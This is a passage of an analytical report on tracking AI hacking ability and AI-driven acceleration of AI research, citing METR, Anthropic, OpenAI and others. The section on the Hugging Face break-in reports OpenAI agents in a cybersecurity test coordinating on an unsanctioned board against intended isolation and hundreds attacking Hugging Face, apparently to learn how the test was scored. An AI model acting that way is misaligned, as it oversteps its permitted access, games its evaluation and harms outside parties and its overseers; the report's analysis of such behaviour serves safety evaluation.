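Only a day before Anthropic's announcement, Clark (2026), in *Import AI 452*, reported a similar estimate by the safety organisation Lyptus Research, which found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* puts the best models' horizon at about three hours. GPT-5.3-Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 when the researchers allowed it five times as many tokens, as large an increase as ten months of progress at the measured rate would bring.

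Another limitation is that Epoch AI assembled its hacking index only in June, two months after the event it describes. The evidence on compute is also thin because, as Costa found, public estimates are missing for the newest closed models. Compute matters to the argument about whether April was a surprise because thezvi, in *Claude Mythos #3*, thinks the model fits the earlier trend after allowing for the time that had passed and companies' renewed ability to train larger models. If so, the model's size might have given early notice, but only to people inside Anthropic.

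### Why one strong skill was enough

Mythos Preview was far from human-level in many respects. Only one of 18 Anthropic staff surveyed thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Staff said it was weak at managing vague, week-long tasks, understanding the organisation's priorities and checking its own work. One user who asked it for a technical tutorial found four factual errors, and kept finding mistakes after asking it to check the text.

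None of this greatly reduced its hacking ability, because a computer can test an exploit immediately, whereas a plausible error in a tutorial can go unnoticed. Software tools detect when a program has mishandled its memory, so the model can try an idea, see whether it worked and try again.

People can also supply what the model lacks. A criminal who cannot write exploits may know which hospital to attack and how to collect a ransom. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that early users still had to direct the models and check their results. This need for human work limits fully autonomous attacks but gives little protection against an attacker willing to do it.

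People have needed less and less expertise to hack with AI. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes a study in which novices and technically trained people struggled with difficult hacking challenges, even with eight hours and the chatbots of August 2025. People without hacking expertise can now solve all of those challenges using publicly available agents.

An attacker needs only the skills that the attack uses, so Mythos Preview's weaknesses in other areas were no reason for reassurance. But to complete the simulated network attack, it had to read unfamiliar code, plan and recover from mistakes, all of which are useful in ordinary programming. Measures of general progress were therefore relevant, and the rapid rise in METR's time horizons was a reason to test hacking ability more often. Those measures could not show, however, when the combination of these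 skills would become dangerous.

### Separating hacking from general progress

Developers may not be able to keep improving their models without creating this danger, because hacking ability may be hard to separate from other abilities. Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to exploit software. Carlini and colleagues attribute its hacking ability to general improvements in programming, reasoning and autonomy, which also made the model better at repairing flaws.

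Results from other companies' models support this explanation. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) cites results that AISI published on 30 April, in which a second developer's model scored 71.4% on expert hacking tasks, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview. The paper argues that restricting a model gives defenders time, but less than policymakers assume, because other models soon reach the same level. AISI later found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, performed about as well on narrow hacking tasks as the best models released four months earlier.

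The Chinese company Moonshot tried to separate hacking from other abilities directly by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%.

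Without the removal, the score would have risen by 57.5 percentage points over the previous model's. The removal reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. In log-odds, a fairer scale for scores this high, it reduced the gain by just over a quarter. The removal doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, which would be a real obstacle if failures had serious consequences for an attacker. But most of the improvement remained, presumably because it came from material that Moonshot had good reasons to keep, such as ordinary programming.

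The removal does not seem to have ruined the model for other purposes. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) reports that the model led open-weight models on an index of general performance. Determining the removal's full effect would require comparing both versions on many ordinary tasks and more than one hacking test. More aggressive filtering might remove more of the hacking ability, but it would probably begin to remove knowledge that programmers and defenders need.

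Moonshot also published the model's files in November, so other people can train it further. This fine-tuning is cheap, and someone with a collection of attack material might use it to restore much of what Moonshot removed. Filtering may work better for biological weapons, which depend more on specialised facts that a model cannot easily infer. Hacking depends more on reasoning about code, and most of the information needed to attack a program is in the program itself.

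### The break-in at Hugging Face

Even a perfect measure of hacking ability would not show whether an AI system will attack anyone. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test in July 2026 had not been told to do so. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seems to have been to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI could have inferred from high scores on hacking tests that such an attack was possible, but not that agents would attempt one for this reason. Roughly 500 agents apparently used the same board without taking part, and ability scores could not have predicted which agents would join. Learning whether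 agents will attack requires testing how they behave when breaking a rule would help them, and monitoring what they do during ordinary work.

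## AI speeding up AI research in 2026

Faster AI research matters because it would bring every later dangerous ability sooner, including some that nobody has written a test for. If a model that can help experts design new pathogens is two years away at the old pace of progress, doubling that pace would make it one year away, but legislatures and vaccine makers would still work at their usual speed.

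The acceleration could also compound, since each better model speeds up work on the next. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (August 2025) noted that some economic models predicted many years of progress, at the 2025 rate, within months. In November 2026, METR estimated that one company was already improving its models about twice as fast as before.

Public benchmarks can't measure how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives the example of CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can rerun a published paper's code and reproduce its results. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and saturated the test fifteen months later. That was a large gain in a useful research skill, but it did not show how much faster research was going. Outsiders need evidence from inside AI companies to measure that.

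### Milestones named after jobs

OpenAI describes its progress in terms of human jobs. In autumn 2025 it set a goal of building an "automated research intern" by September 2026, and on 6 September it announced that it had succeeded. Its next goal, set for March 2028, is an "automated AI researcher" that would work under human supervision to advance both AI and methods for aligning it.

OpenAI judged the first milestone by its own measurements. It defined the milestone as a system that "can carry out" well-defined research tasks but gave no success rate, so the phrase could mean succeeding nine times in ten or one time in three. The definition also allows human direction, so a system can meet it despite needing human intervention, as agents often did on longer tasks. The automated researcher milestone is even more open to interpretation because OpenAI has set a date for it but no test.

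AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, part of a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, starts with a different job. Its first milestone is a "superhuman coder", an AI that does the coding in AI research much faster than the best human engineer and is cheap enough to run in many copies. For each milestone, the forecast estimates how much AI would speed up the discovery of better algorithms, from 5 times for the superhuman coder to 2,000 times for superintelligence. These estimates make the milestones more informative than OpenAI's, because they indicate how much each one matters. But the forecasters acknowledge that they relied heavily on intuition.

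More recently, the AI Futures Project has suggested a simple way to estimate when a similar milestone, the "Automated Coder", will arrive. If AI makes coding *u* times as fast, the method assumes that *u* − 1 grows exponentially. The example below uses the project's starting values, but its doubling time of six months for *u* − 1 and its threshold of *u* = 5 for the milestone are invented.

| Present speed-up in coding | Basis | Months until a fivefold speed-up |
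|---:|---|---:|
| 1.04 | Near the bottom of METR's estimates from its trial with developers | 40 |
| 2 | Median estimate of Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project | 12 |
| 4 | Average in an April 2026 survey of Anthropic staff | 2.5 |

The forecast ranges from under three months to over three years, depending only on how much AI speeds up AI research now, so measuring that speed-up is as important as predicting how it will grow.

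### Counting agents, code and experiments

OpenAI's September report shows how quickly its researchers adopted agents. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices customers pay, and the heaviest-using tenth more than $7,000. Agents across the research organisation ran for a total of 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Before June, they ran for less time than people worked. Experiments per active experimenter were also at their highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025.

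All of these figures could rise without research speeding up. An agent that fails and starts again runs for longer than one that succeeds the first time. OpenAI's computing power also grew significantly, so researchers might have run more experiments even without agents. The company warns that such counts are easy to collect but hard to interpret.

Researchers posted fewer requests in one of OpenAI's main technical support channels, and one team stopped holding its help sessions because so few people came. As far as OpenAI knows, the requests did not move to another human-run channel, which suggests that agents were solving real problems. This decline may be better evidence of AI's usefulness to researchers than more impressive-looking statistics.

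OpenAI also sorted the agents' output into six phases of research: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Output in every phase grew between January and August, but high-level planning remained a very small share of the total. The small share may make the agents look worse at planning than they are, since a plan takes fewer words than a program and researchers may prefer to make such decisions themselves.

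The success rates in OpenAI's November report suggest that the company could hand most checks on training runs to agents, while engineers would still do much of the difficult programming. The two reports show fairly well which work agents do, but not how much sooner OpenAI's next model will be ready.

Anthropic has reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used this figure to estimate how much more research each person was producing. The estimate is less than eightfold because coding is only part of the job. In one common economic model, output is proportional to the square root of the product of code and other work. If code increases eightfold and other work stays the same, output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8.

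Every model Kwa tried gave a factor above 2 from coding agents alone. But the calculation assumes that each line of code is as good and as concise as before. If agents write twice as many lines to do the same job, the real increase in code is fourfold, and the square-root model gives exactly 2. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

Staff surveys are even weaker evidence. According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the fourfold speed-up in the April survey would mean that Anthropic could do just as well without AI if each technical employee fit four hours of work, including thinking and meetings, into every hour. The essay describes a speed-up that large as very unlikely.

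People's estimates also depend on whether they are asked about speed or value. In METR's survey of AI users, respondents said AI had made them three times as fast at the median, but had made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Someone who uses AI to quickly finish a minor task they would otherwise have skipped gains more speed than value.

Anthropic used a staff survey in its February 2026 risk report to argue that its models were far from automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the report in May and found that the survey provided little evidence for this. The sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based on other evidence. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

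### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR then measured the acceleration more directly. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. A week later, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people. Chan and Huamani report in the Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) that METR accepts no payment for such work, although AI companies give it free use of their models.

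The main published measure is the AECI, Anthropic's index of scores on many benchmarks. METR compared how fast the index rose from March 2024 to October 2025 with how fast it rose after that.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace since October 2025, relative to before |
|---|---:|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other reasonable analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
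| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 not surprising |

Anthropic progressed at 1.9 times the old pace, making almost two years of progress in one. METR gives two possible reasons why the figure across all developers is lower: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Many of the benchmarks are close to saturation, and they cover well-specified tasks, so the index could rise twice as fast without models becoming useful in messier work twice as fast.

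The index also doesn't explain why progress sped up. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but considers this estimate very uncertain, and Anthropic redacted the reasoning behind it. METR thinks other factors probably influenced the start of the acceleration in late 2025. One of these could be Anthropic's later adoption of large-scale reinforcement learning.

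Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The removed evidence includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. It also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety.

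METR was able to disclose that these redactions had happened and that its conclusions depended on them. It acknowledged that it might lose access in future if it criticised redactions. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed the person's work. These disclosures help readers judge METR's independence, but they don't replace the missing data.

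Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. This makes it less likely that METR found acceleration because it expected to.

Mowshowitz adds that the acceleration is much clearer when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. An outsider looking only at the public models could reasonably have concluded that there was one jump, at Claude Mythos Preview, and that the pace was otherwise unchanged. METR's access therefore mattered even for a measure as simple as a trend in benchmark scores.

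### A threshold at twice the speed

The exact speedup matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a factor of 2. In the July 2026 version, as summarised by Cotra (2026) in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, a model crosses the threshold if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. Anthropic must also be able to plausibly attribute this to AI automating research, rather than to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

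Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Anthropic wrote in the filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR's confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is consistent with both positions.

The company had faced the same problem in August, when its public risk report stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in that version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

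METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low, but METR thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. No measurement of this kind is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. A rule could allow for this imprecision by taking effect when the upper end of the estimate reaches the threshold, much as Anthropic applied stricter biological safeguards once it could no longer rule out a danger.

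### From faster progress to faster researchers

Doubling the pace of progress requires more than doubling the pace of researchers. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, explains this with a simple model. A model's ability depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods used to train it. When two quantities are multiplied, their growth rates add:

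*g*<sub>total</sub> = *g*<sub>compute</sub> + *g*<sub>methods</sub>

Suppose compute and methods used to contribute equally to progress, each growing at a rate of 1, for a total of 2. To double the total to 4 while compute keeps growing at 1, methods must improve at a rate of 3, three times as fast as before. If methods had contributed twice as much as compute, they would need to improve 2.5 times as fast.

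Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experimental compute matter equally, so methods improve in proportion to √(labour × compute). If AI adds only labour, improving methods three times as fast takes nine times as much labour. Cotra's range is about 4 to 9 times.

The required speed-up then grows, because faster research uses up the easy improvements sooner. Cotra roughly guesses that researchers now need a speed-up of 10 times, and Anthropic staff informally report one of about 12 times. The similarity of these figures only weakly supports the model, because self-reports can be unreliable. Developers in METR's first trial thought AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down.

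Squaring also magnifies any error in the original estimate of acceleration. The table applies Cotra's model to three of METR's figures, assuming that compute and methods had contributed equally and that AI caused 80% of the acceleration. It leaves out the extra labour needed as ideas get harder to find.

| Acceleration overall | Acceleration from AI alone | Speed-up needed in methods | Speed-up needed in labour |
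|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.4 | 1.32 | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| 1.9 | 1.72 | 2.4 | 6 |
| 2.8 | 2.44 | 3.9 | 15 |

The same assessment could therefore mean that researchers work less than three times as fast or about fifteen times as fast. The lowest figure is close to the result of the square-root calculation from Anthropic's code, while the highest would mean that AI had already taken over nearly all the work.

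### Two tests of judgement

A researcher's judgement includes knowing which experiment to run next and which question to ask. Recent tests of these two skills gave opposite results.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) tested how well models choose experiments on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The models designed experiments and drew conclusions, but the same coding agent ran all the experiments, so better programming could not explain one model's advantage over another. The human baseline for each task was the best attempt from a group of 24 recruited experts. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as this baseline. If the best human attempt needed 100 hours on a set of chips, Opus 5.5 would need about 43 hours on the same chips to get as far.

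Efficiency on TasteVal has doubled about every three months since December 2025. On that trend, models matched the best human attempts only about three and a half months before Opus 5.5.

Using compute more efficiently could greatly speed up research. In Cotra's model, using compute 2.3 times as efficiently has the same effect as having 2.3 times as much of it. Methods would improve about 1.5 times (√2.3) as fast with no extra labour. Making them improve three times as fast would take about 4 times the current labour, instead of 9 times.

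METR's November tests, by Kinniment and colleagues, included tasks with no automatic way to check success. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's staff scored them. Newsroom America, relaying a report by MIT Technology Review, says the staff considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

One likely explanation for the contrast is that TasteVal gives the model a research task and a measurable result to aim for. A model that designs an evaluation must decide what is worth measuring, and it may not learn whether it chose well until other researchers have tried to use the evaluation. Reinforcement learning is easier to apply to tasks with a measurable result, because developers can reward success automatically.

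Together, the two tests suggest that AI can already choose experiments well within a project but is still poor at choosing the project. Neither test is conclusive. TasteVal has only eight tasks, and the best researchers at a leading company might beat its recruited experts. METR's result depends on the standards of its own staff, who are professional evaluation designers and might reject many proposals from competent people too.

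### The limit set by the remaining work

How much this weakness matters depends on how much of the work it affects. The computer architect Gene Amdahl described the general problem in 1967, when engineers hoped to speed up programs by running parts of them on several processors. If AI speeds up a share *p* of the work by a factor *s*, the total speed-up is

*S* = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI does 90 days of the work instantly. The project still takes 10 days, so the speed-up is tenfold. Making the AI better at the work it already does instantly would not shorten the project further.

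| Share of work AI speeds up | Total speed-up if AI is 10 times as fast at it | Total speed-up if AI does it instantly |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |
| 100% | 10 | No limit |

The last tasks to be automated affect the speed of research far more than the first ones, which is the best argument for caring about human parity on every task. Automating the first half of the work at most doubles the speed, but going from 90% to 99% raises the maximum speedup from 10 times to 100 times. Choosing a research direction may take only a few per cent of researchers' time, but it could limit the overall pace once AI can do the rest. OpenAI also expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks.

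The formula also helps check large claims. For researchers at Anthropic to work 12 times as fast, AI would have to cut the time their work takes by at least 92%. A sixfold speed-up would require a cut of at least 83%, and a 2.7-fold speed-up at least 63%.

METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". That does not rule out a twelvefold speed-up, because directing agents might take people very little time. But the lower figures seem more believable, because OpenAI's agents often needed human help on longer tasks.

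The first reply to the argument for parity is that a dangerous speed-up doesn't require it. If AI instantly did half the work, research labour would go twice as fast, and even a tenfold speed-up would leave people doing a tenth of the work. Well before AI matched people at everything, governments would have much less time to prepare for new abilities. METR's criticism of the February risk report was about this case.

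Even an AI that matched people at every research task would still have to wait for experiments to run on the available chips. If experiments take up 20 of a project's 100 days and AI does everything else instantly, the project still takes 20 days, which is only a fivefold speed-up. Better choice of experiments could shorten the wait, and so could an AI far better than people at designing experiments that need less compute.

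The other reply is that Amdahl's formula treats the division of work as fixed, whereas a company can use a strong skill to make up for a weak one. Suppose one in five of a researcher's ideas improves a model, compared with one in twenty of an AI's. The AI is worse at choosing ideas, but it will find as many improvements if it can test four times as many ideas. This takes four times as much computing power, so it works best for ideas that researchers can try on a small model first.

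Companies also redirect resources when work on a model is restricted. In August, early evidence of dangerous hacking ability led OpenAI to restrict work on its Astra model, and the computing power allocated to models of this kind for reinforcement learning fell by 59.2% in a week. Increased use by other models offset about 85% of the decline, although that work may have been less valuable.

Making many attempts can only partly replace judgement, because someone has to recognise the good ones. A thousand agents can try a thousand changes to a training method, and a short test run will show which ones help. If they instead propose a thousand new evaluations, a person has to read them all, or a model has to pick the best. METR's result on philosophical arguments suggests that models can't yet reliably judge work that has no clear right answer.

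The main question is therefore how much of AI research produces results that a computer can check. Much of model training does, since researchers can measure loss and benchmark scores, but a computer can't check whether those scores are still meaningful. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year. The details are redacted, so outsiders cannot tell whether METR expects AI to take over these judgements or expects research to speed up even if AI does not.
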